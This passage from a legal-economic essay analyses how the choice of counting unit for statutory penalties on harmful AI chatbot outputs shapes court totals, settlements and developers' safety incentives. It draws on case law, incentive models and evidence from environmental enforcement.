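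Courts would therefore normally apply the *Bajakajian* test to an attorney general's civil penalty and the *Williams* test to a user's statutory damages. A company can also raise due process against the government, as Dish did. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019) that the ban on excessive fines applies to the states, so Meta can invoke the ban against the $25 billion judgment in New Mexico's Cambridge Analytica case. The ban does not cover payments that only compensate the government for a loss, because they are not fines.

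The test is hard for a defendant to meet. In *Jouppi v. State* (2025), the Alaska Supreme Court applied the *Bajakajian* factors and allowed the state to take a pilot's airplane. A $10 million penalty for 10,000 outputs that encourage self-harm would probably survive too.

Counting violations by the size of a company's audience is riskier for a state. The developer that falsely advertised its chatbot as never giving instructions for self-harm faced a $1 billion penalty when every user counted, which works out to $400,000 for each of the 2,500 people who received a harmful output. The developer could argue that its number of users, like the amount of Bajakajian's cash, is a poor measure of the harm. The state would reply that deceiving the other 997,500 users was also wrong.

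### Each violation or the whole total

The Seventh and Ninth Circuits disagree about whether due process can limit a total when the amount per violation is lawful. The Eighth Circuit is closer to the Ninth. By the time the trial judge in *ViSalus* refused to reduce the award, the Eighth Circuit had already held in a robocall case that a similar total violated due process, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. The Supreme Court declined to hear *ViSalus* in 2023, so companies face different rules in different parts of the country.

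Three arguments support reviewing only the amount per violation. No one can identify the call at which $500 per call becomes unfair. Reducing the total gives the worst offenders the lowest penalty per violation. And a legislature worried about large totals can cap them itself, as Congress did in the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, which limits statutory damages in a class action to $500,000 or 1% of the debt collector's net worth, whichever is less. Congress put no such cap in the Telephone Consumer Protection Act.

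Scheuerman (2009) argues the opposite in *Due Process Forgotten*, that combining statutory damages with class actions can lead to absurd liability. Tallman reasoned in *ViSalus* that this can happen because the $500 for each call covers compensation, deterrence and punishment together, so once a court adds up enough awards, the total can go far beyond what compensation and deterrence require.

Tallman's reasoning fits AI models better than Easterbrook's. Dish's retailers kept placing calls, whereas a developer can cause thousands of harmful outputs with one careless decision about a safeguard. Having made only one such decision is less of an excuse if the developer kept the model running after learning of the problem.

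The disagreement matters mainly when a statute fixes the amount per violation. It has little practical effect when the judge can choose the amount, since Easterbrook would also have rejected a $660 billion award. But if Congress had required exactly $10,000 for every unlawful call, the trial judge in *Dish* could not have chosen a smaller amount, and Easterbrook's reasoning seems to leave no way to reduce the $660 billion total.

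### What a reduction leaves of the unit

The choice of unit still matters even though courts can cut an excessive total. They rarely do so on constitutional grounds, and the totals in the running example are probably too small for that. A court could accept $10 million, $2.5 million or $1,000 for the same facts, so the Constitution would not determine which one the developer owes.

Even after a judge cuts the total, its size can depend on the unit counted. In *Montera v. Premier Nutrition*, a federal court in California applied New York law to a false-advertising class action on behalf of New York buyers. The law firm Jenner & Block's article *Montera v. Premier Nutrition Corporation* reports that the trial judge awarded less than 10% of what the plaintiffs sought but still more than five times their actual damages. He still counted each product sold, so a buyer of ten products added ten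 times as much to the total as a buyer of one. According to Reed Smith, another law firm, the Ninth Circuit approved counting $50 per violation instead of per plaintiff, then sent the total back for review under the *ViSalus* factors.

The table applies three approaches to the running example. The first uses the fixed $1,000 per violation. In the second, a judge cuts that amount to $100. The third follows Easterbrook and assumes the statute allows *up to* $1,000 per violation. It puts the harm at $200 per affected user, or $500,000 in all, and doubles that total.

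| Unit | $1,000 each | Cut to $100 each | Twice the harm, up to $1,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Conversation | $4 million | $400,000 | $1 million |
| User | $2.5 million | $250,000 | $1 million |
| Day | $30,000 | $3,000 | $30,000 |
| Policy failure | $1,000 | $100 | $1,000 |

If a judge cuts the amount per violation, the largest total is still ten thousand times the smallest. If the judge starts from the harm instead, counting outputs, conversations or users gives the same total, but the maximum still depends on the unit counted. A judge who counts days or policy failures cannot reach a total of $1 million, however great the harm.

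The unit also affects settlements, because most defendants have to decide whether to settle long before a court reviews the total. Wakefield sued in October 2015, and the size of the award was still undecided more than eight years later. Klotz writes that companies facing such totals are under great pressure to settle even if they did little harm. A developer that thinks a court is equally likely to count outputs or users would expect to owe $6.25 million on average. If the statute clearly counted users, the developer would have no reason to offer more than $2.5 million to settle the penalty.

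### Limits tied to a company's size

A cap based on turnover can make the choice of unit matter less. Suppose the law in the running example limited the total to 3% of annual turnover, the percentage in the EU AI Act's ceiling for most duties. A developer with a turnover of $100 million would owe at most $3 million. Counting outputs or conversations would reach that cap, and counting users would give $2.5 million, so the state would gain only $500,000 by arguing for outputs over users.

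For a developer with a turnover of $10 billion, the cap would be $300 million, well above every total in the example, so the choice of unit would matter as much as before. A flat cap like Idaho's $500,000 limits companies of every size, but it may be too small to matter to the largest. European authorities avoid the problem for large companies because they do not multiply a penalty by the number of violations.

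Easterbrook's objection to using Dish's profits does not rule out a cap of this kind. He accepted that legislatures can make wealth relevant, but he objected to the judge using it as her starting point. A cap only limits how high the penalty can go. The penalty could still far exceed the harm if an authority treated the cap as the normal fine.

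## How the choice of unit changes what a developer does

A developer decides how much to spend on safety long before a court reviews any total. That decision depends on how much the spending would reduce the penalty, which can differ greatly between units that produce the same bill. In the running example, $1,000 per output and $4,000 per user both come to $10 million. Halving the number of harmful outputs would halve the first bill but might barely reduce the second.

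### The developer's calculation

In a simple model, the developer chooses one number, *p*, which is the probability that an output is harmful. The other symbols are:

- *C*(*p*), the cost of getting the rate down to *p* through training, filters and staff (a lower rate costs more)
- *N*, the number of outputs in a month
- *h*, the harm one harmful output does, in dollars
- *q*, the probability that a regulator detects a harmful output and charges for it
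- *f*, the penalty for each harmful output the regulator detects

The developer expects *N* × *p* harmful outputs and expects to pay for a share *q* of them. If it cares only about money, it chooses the *p* that minimises:

*C*(*p*) + *N* × *p* × *q* × *f*

The cost to everyone, including the people harmed, is:

*C*(*p*) + *N* × *p* × *h*

These are equal when *q* × *f* = *h*, so the right penalty is *f* = *h*/*q*. If a harmful output does $1,000 of harm and the regulator detects one in four, the penalty should be $4,000. A lower penalty leads the developer to spend too little on safety, and a higher one leads it to spend more than the value of the harm prevented.

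In *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), the economist Gary Becker treated offenders as people who weigh their gain against the size and likelihood of the punishment. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) apply similar reasoning in *Punitive Damages*, arguing that damages should ordinarily exceed the harm only when the injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability. Judge Easterbrook asked for much the same calculation in *Dish*.

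Both *h* and *q* are hard to measure. Bad advice may do no harm or may contribute to a death. And *q* may fall as a model improves, because investigators look hardest at chatbots that attract many complaints. If *q* falls in proportion to *p*, a fixed penalty rewards a small improvement twice, since the developer produces fewer harmful outputs and is less likely to pay for each one. A court can avoid this by estimating *q* separately in each case.

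### Why a per-user penalty makes repeat harm cheap

Under a per-user rule, a user with *k* outputs counts once if at least one is harmful, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A slight rise in *p* increases the user's expected number of harmful outputs by *k* times the change, but it increases the chance that she counts by only *k*(1 − *p*)^(*k* − 1) times the change. At the same penalty per unit, the per-user rule therefore gives the developer (1 − *p*)^(*k* − 1) times the incentive that a per-output rule gives. This factor is the probability that her other *k* − 1 outputs are all harmless, which is the only case in which one more harmful output increases the total penalty.

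For an average user in the running example, with *p* at 0.02% and *k* at 50, the per-user rule keeps 99% of the incentive. For a vulnerable user whose conversations lead to a harmful output 10% of the time, it keeps only about 0.6%, because she will almost certainly receive at least one harmful output, and any after the first add nothing to the developer's penalty.

The table shows what the developer saves by making the model safer for this one vulnerable user, who receives 50 outputs over ten conversations. Each violation costs the developer $1,000, each harmful output does $1,000 of harm, and every violation is detected.

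| Unit | Saved by halving her risk to 5% | Saved by removing her risk |
|---|---|---|
| Output | $2,500 | $5,000 |
| Conversation | $1,833 | $4,095 |
| User | $72 | $995 |
| Day | Nothing while others are still harmed | Nothing while others are still harmed |
| Policy failure | Nothing | Nothing |
| *Harm avoided* | *$2,500* | *$5,000* |

Raising the penalty to $4,000 per user makes the total penalty in the running example equal the harm, but it only partly fixes the incentive. Removing the vulnerable user's risk completely would save the developer $3,979, about 80% of the harm avoided. Halving the risk would save it only $287, although that would prevent $2,500 of harm. A high per-user penalty therefore works fairly well when the developer can eliminate a flaw, but badly when it can only reduce one.

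A rule that counts people depicted in images has the same weakness. The Mr. Deepfakes forum had about eleven videos per person, so about ten of every eleven would have added nothing to the count. The default rule proposed earlier restores part of the incentive by starting a new count once the operator has notice.

### Longer threads and slower repairs

The vulnerable user would receive harmful outputs in about four of her ten conversations. If the developer merged them into one thread, there would be only one violation under a per-conversation rule, and the expected bill would fall by about three-quarters without any change to the answers. OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long chats, so merging the conversations could also increase the harm. A drafter can prevent this by defining a conversation as everything a user and a chatbot exchange in one day.

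Developers can also manipulate a count of outputs. An image generator could put four pictures in one file, and a chatbot could give one long answer instead of four short ones.

A single charge per policy failure gives the developer a reason to avoid flaws before release. But once a flaw exists, the developer owes the same amount whether it repairs the model the same day or a year later. Suppose an emergency repair costs $2 million and works at once, while a routine update costs $500,000 and takes ten days. If each harmful output does $1,000 of harm, the chatbot in the running example does about $333,000 of harm a day. The emergency repair would prevent about $3.3 million of harm for an extra $1.5 million, but a developer facing a single charge would save money by choosing the routine update.

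If detection were certain, a penalty of $333,000 a day would make the emergency repair cheaper than waiting. Under New York's maximum of $15,000 a day for AI companions, ten days of delay would add only $150,000 to the penalty, so the developer would still wait.

A daily charge does not reward partial progress. A developer that cut its harmful outputs from 333 a day to 30 would owe the same as before. The right daily charge also depends on traffic. The small service with 5,000 outputs a month causes an average of about $33 of harm a day, so a charge of $333,000 would be ten thousand times too high.

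### Cheaper ways to lower the bill

In the model, the developer can lower its bill only by making outputs safer. In practice it has other options, and the easiest is to refuse more requests. Suppose someone asks about combining two medicines. A good answer is worth $5 to her and earns the developer one cent, and there is a 1 in 2,000 chance that the answer will be harmful. The expected harm is 50 cents, which is less than the $5 benefit, so she should get an answer. But under a per-output penalty the developer would expect to pay 50 cents to earn one cent, so it refuses.

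These refusals are likely to be most common on questions about medicine, suicide and abuse, where good answers are also valuable. A per-user rule instead gives developers a reason to close the accounts of users who show signs of distress. A regulator could watch for both by requiring developers to report how often they refuse harmless requests and how many accounts they close. The problem is also smaller where the law requires only reasonable measures, because a careful developer then owes nothing for an occasional bad answer.

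Keeping fewer logs lowers *q* rather than *p*. If deletion cut the share of harmful outputs that a regulator could prove from 90% to 10%, the expected bill in the running example would fall from $9 million to $1 million without making anyone safer. Deleting logs helps a developer most when the law counts outputs or users, because a regulator can often prove a policy failure, and the number of days it lasted, from complaints, tests and release records. A law that counts outputs or users should therefore require developers to keep logs for a fixed period, even though this reduces privacy.

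A developer may also avoid looking for flaws. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) describes companies' fear that investigating their own pollution will produce "emissions of evidence". The brewer Coors paid for a study of its Colorado plant and found that spilled beer was releasing illegal amounts of ethanol. After Coors disclosed this, the state sought more than $1 million in fines for violations it would otherwise never have known about.

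Higher penalties for known flaws strengthen this fear. Under California's SB 1119, a developer that finds a flaw and doesn't fix it might triple its potential penalty, because the violation could then count as intentional instead of negligent. Repairing the flaw avoids this, so the temptation not to test is greatest for flaws that are expensive to repair. A developer gains much less from not looking if it is treated as knowing whatever ordinary monitoring would have shown.

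Some companies leave the market. In May 2020 Clearview AI, which built a facial recognition tool from billions of photos on social media, ended its contracts with private customers in Illinois, citing the state's biometric privacy law. Hartzog, in *BIPA*, treats this as a success for the law. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, complains in its 2024 statement *Updates to Illinois Biometric Privacy Law Too Small a Step* that the law has led companies to limit their products in Illinois or leave. Whether an exit is good depends on whether the product did more harm than good, which the number of exits doesn't measure.

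Small and large companies also respond differently. Raising a penalty beyond what a company can pay adds no further incentive. A start-up with $1 million in assets can lose at most $1 million, whether it owes $2.5 million counted by user or $10 million counted by output. If violations are counted by output, a small service may also owe nothing for months and then owe more than it can pay. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *A Bad Match* repeats the Illinois Chamber's claim that suits under the biometric law mostly affect small businesses, which cannot afford large compliance departments. Both groups represent businesses that could be sued, but the concern is reasonable where smaller companies do not have lower compliance costs.

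### The argument over high exposure

Hartzog, a law professor, argues for large private damages because attorneys general have limited staff and many other duties, and companies can put political pressure on them. He notes that Facebook's share price rose 2% after the FTC announced a $5 billion fine over Cambridge Analytica. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags*, a 2019 case about a child's fingerprint at an amusement park, the Illinois Supreme Court let people sue under the biometric law without proving injury beyond the violation itself. It reasoned that the threat of such suits gives companies the "strongest possible incentive" to obey, and that obeying costs little compared with the harm violations could cause.

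The share price is weak evidence, because investors may have expected a larger fine. Hartzog also wrote before October 2026, when a judge ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $25 billion in the state's own Cambridge Analytica case. If that judgment survives an appeal, it will weaken his view that only private suits can deter large companies. His argument is strongest where the remedy is easy, as with a consent form, but preventing every harmful output from a model that samples its answers is much harder.

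Goldberg and Hansen argue in *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation* against private suits over AI by people who have suffered no injury. They wrote for the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, but both work at Shook, Hardy & Bacon, a law firm known for defending companies. They say that developers cannot foresee every error and that the threat of a huge total penalty forces companies to settle weak claims. In California, lawyers used to multiply a fixed fine by the number of advertisements that contained a small mistake. One suit sought tens of millions of dollars from Subway because its "foot-long" sandwiches sometimes measured 11½ inches. In 2004 voters limited such suits to people who had lost money or property.

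They contrast an average payout of $506 to people in Illinois biometric cases with $11.5 million for the lawyers. Both figures come from Chamber of Progress' *Who Benefits from BIPA?*, which based them on only eight consumer settlements, while workers who had to scan in and out brought 88% of the suits. The comparison also mixes units, since the $506 is per person and the $11.5 million is per law firm. A fair comparison would set the lawyers' total against the whole class's total.

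Chamber of Progress is a lobby group whose partners include Amazon, Apple, Google and the AI music company Suno. It has asked the Trump administration to oppose large statutory damages in copyright cases, according to Complete Music Update's *After Anthropic’s $1.5 billion settlement, big tech takes aim at statutory damages* (2025). The group says Congress designed these damages for "discrete acts" rather than for AI training. One of its examples is the rule against getting around YouTube's copy protection, which record labels have accused Suno of breaking. The rule carries damages of $200 to $2,500 per act, so a company that took the same song three times could owe three awards. Counting acts does suit automated copying badly, as the group argues, and that is a reason to choose another unit, such as the song. Copyright owners would add that AI companies can avoid the risk by buying licences.

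Goldberg and Hansen want to replace private suits with notices from attorneys general that give companies a chance to fix violations. They report that California's attorney general brought companies into compliance in 75% of the cases where his office sent such notices under the state's privacy law. This shows that many companies respond to a notice, but not how many would have obeyed the law earlier if the first violation had carried a penalty.

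If a developer can cure violations without penalty, *f* is zero in the model until the notice arrives. The chatbot in the running example could produce 30,000 harmful outputs during New Hampshire's 90-day cure period, and the developer would owe no penalty if it repaired the chatbot at the end. Goldberg and Hansen would go further and reserve penalties for malicious uses that cause specific harm. A merely careless developer would then risk only damage to its reputation and claims from people who could prove an injury.

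### What happened when violations had a price

California's wastewater rules provide the closest test of a fixed charge per violation. A treatment plant's discharges, like a chatbot's outputs, vary partly by chance. The state charges $3,000 for each serious violation, which means exceeding a permit limit by at least 20% or 40%, depending on the pollutant. The California State Water Resources Control Board also counts a new violation for every full 30 days that a report is missing.

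California enacted the charge in 1999 but enforced it poorly, and by 2007 the state had a backlog of more than 12,000 violations. Officials began to clear the backlog in 2008, and many facilities received their first penalties. Treves, Lin and colleagues (2025) used this change in enforcement to study the effect of the charge in *Do mandatory minimum penalties and penalty relief work?*

Late reports from private companies fell sharply. But when the researchers compared public sewage plants in California with those in 33 other states, they found no clear effect on pollution. Ammonia, solids and organic waste showed no sign of a drop. Bacteria may have fallen, but chance could explain the difference. The evidence on late reports is less secure, because the researchers could not compare them with reports in other states.

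Compliance costs probably explain much of the contrast. Filing a report on time is cheap, but one plant operator told the researchers that "you can't do anything in wastewater for $3,000." One city set aside about $30,000 a year for the fines. Pismo Beach, a city of about 8,000 people, acted after penalties reached about $375,000 and the local press noticed. It completed a $14 million overhaul in 2006, and violations dropped.

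Paso Robles paid nearly $1 million between 2004 and 2016 while its violations rose from about 10 a year to more than 100. Part of the problem was salt from residents' water softeners. The city tried and failed to discourage their use, and eventually paid for a $49 million upgrade to its sewage plant. A developer that blames harmful outputs on its users' prompts is in a similar position, although retraining a model is usually faster than rebuilding a sewage plant.

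These results suggest that a fixed charge per violation changes behaviour when the total exceeds the cost of the remedy, whether after one violation or several. A public plant may respond less than a company would, since voters and councils control its budget. One of the researchers helps run the penalty programme, but the findings were mostly disappointing and do not suggest bias in the programme's favour.

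Other research found larger effects. Resources' *Improving Clean Water Act Enforcement* describes a study of the paper industry in which the violation rate at other facilities fell by about two-thirds after a state fined one facility. Warning letters had no effect, which is a reason to doubt that cure notices would work without a credible threat of penalties. Gray and Shimshack's (2011) research review, *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement*, concludes that enforcement reduces emissions as well as violations, so companies do more than correct their paperwork.

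Evidence from air pollution also bears on whether to penalize later violations more heavily. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimates that if the federal government stopped treating repeat polluters more harshly but kept total fines the same, damage from pollution would rise by 164%. The estimate comes from a model of how plants decide to invest, not from an actual repeal.

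Shimshack and Ward (2018), in *Costly sanctions and the treatment of frequent violators in regulatory settings*, found that an additional sanction under the Clean Water Act prevents ten times as many violations when directed at infrequent violators than at frequent ones. Regulators spend little to maintain the threat because they seldom have to carry it out against infrequent violators. A charge that rises with each violation may therefore work well, but the first violation should still carry a charge.

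None of these studies covers AI developers. Most of the chatbot laws are too new for a good study of their effects, and the biometric cases can't substitute for one. Clearview left Illinois nearly three years before the state's highest court ruled that every scan counts as a violation, so its exit was not a response to that ruling. The predictions here about refusals, longer threads and deleted logs are inferred from the incentives, not measured. A useful study would compare the same chatbot's harmful answers and refusals across states before and after California's per-child penalties begin in July 2027.

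### Daily penalties and credit for self-reporting

US environmental law has long used daily penalties. The maximum court penalty under the Clean Water Act was $25,000 when Congress enacted it and is now $68,445, according to eCFR's *Statutory civil monetary penalties, as adjusted for inflation, and tables*. The legal site Mondaq describes it as applying "per day for each violation", so a plant that breaks two limits for 30 days can face 60 daily penalties. In the running example, one flaw that continued for 30 days would bring about $2.1 million in penalties at this rate, roughly a fifth of the harm.

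The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can also impose some penalties without going to court. One such provision allows up to $27,378 a day, capped at $342,218 in total. A violator charged the full daily amount reaches the cap on the 13th day, after which further delay adds nothing to the penalty under that provision. The agency can still go to court, where the higher daily maximum applies.

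The EPA's Audit Policy encourages companies to look for their own violations. It splits a penalty into two parts, one based on the seriousness of the violation and the other on the money the company saved by breaking the law. The EPA can cancel the first part if the company finds the violation through systematic checks, reports it within 21 days, corrects it, normally within 60 days, and meets the other conditions. If the company meets all the conditions except systematic checks, the EPA can reduce the first part by 75%. In either case, it can still collect the money the company saved.

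How successful a self-reporting programme appears can depend on the unit of violation. Nearly 28,000 facilities reported violations between 1995 and 2020, according to an EPA statement that EHS Daily Advisor quotes, but that count does not measure how serious the violations were. Pfaff and colleagues found that 91.5% of the violations reported under the policy in its early years concerned paperwork, compared with 17.0% in ordinary enforcement. In one set of 600 violations that the agency publicised, 511 came from the telephone company GTE, which had not told local officials about batteries containing acid at 229 sites.

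Later research was more encouraging. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that companies that reported violations and committed to policing themselves went on to improve. An earlier version of the study found this only among facilities with good past records. Companies choose whether to report, so part of the improvement may reflect which companies came forward.

Several conditions would need to change for AI:

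- The 60 days for correction would allow 20,000 more harmful outputs in the running example, so the deadline should be much shorter.
- The EPA excludes violations that a company finds through testing the law requires. A developer whose tests are mandatory would get no credit under that condition.
- It also excludes closely related violations at the same facility within three years. A repaired model will still produce an occasional harmful output, so an AI rule should exclude only failures to repair a known cause.

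By August 2001, 25 states had gone further than the EPA by giving companies a privilege to keep some environmental self-audits out of court. A similar privilege for AI tests would make developers less afraid that testing will create evidence against them, but it could hide proof that a developer knew about a flaw, like the employee warnings that mattered in New Mexico's case against Meta. Lowering penalties for developers that disclose flaws avoids that problem.

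### Charging for both time and people

A law can charge for both each day a policy failure lasts and each person affected. In the running example, a drafter could split the $10 million of harm equally between the two, charging about $167,000 for each of the 30 days and $2,000 for each of the 2,500 affected users. If new people were affected at a steady rate and the developer repaired the flaw after 12 days, it would owe $2 million for the days and $2 million for the 1,000 people affected, a total that again equals the harm.

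The daily part rewards a quick repair even when nobody can identify the people harmed. The other part rewards the developer for protecting people during the repair. If a vulnerable user counted only once, repeat harm to her would still add almost nothing to the penalty. Counting her once for each day she receives a harmful output would largely solve this. If her 50 outputs were spread over ten days, the developer would have about 66% of the incentive to reduce her risk that it would have under per-output counting, compared with 0.6% when she counts once.

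The daily charge should also grow with traffic. One way is to charge ten cents for every output the service produces while the flaw lasts, harmful or not. That comes to $5 million a month for the large service and $500 for the one with 5,000 outputs. A regulator could calculate the charge from just the dates and the total traffic, without reading anyone's conversations. The charge would also give the developer a reason to switch off a flawed feature until it was safe.

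A cap protects companies from ruin but can remove their incentive to fix the problem once they reach it. At these rates, the chatbot's penalties would reach a $500,000 cap like Idaho's on the second day. A drafter could apply the cap only to harm that occurred before the operator had notice, so that each day after notice would add to the penalty. The constitutional limits on the total would still apply.

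Credit for self-reporting should reduce the daily part but not the amount per affected person. Suppose the developer finds the flaw itself and can repair it by day 12. If it reports the flaw and the credit cancels the daily part, it pays $2 million. If it repairs the flaw without reporting it, it owes $4 million, but only if the regulator finds out. If the chance of that is one in five, the expected cost of not reporting is $800,000, which is less than the $2 million it would pay if it reported.

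Under the model, the penalty for a concealed flaw should be divided by *q*, which would raise it to $20 million. The expected cost of silence would then be $4 million, so reporting would be the better choice. A weak threat of detection may help explain why companies reported mostly minor violations to the EPA.

The credit also weakens prevention, because a developer that expects to pay $2 million for $4 million of harm has less reason to prevent the flaw. A drafter can limit this effect by giving credit only to developers that tested the model properly before release, much as the EPA reserves its full reduction for companies that check systematically.
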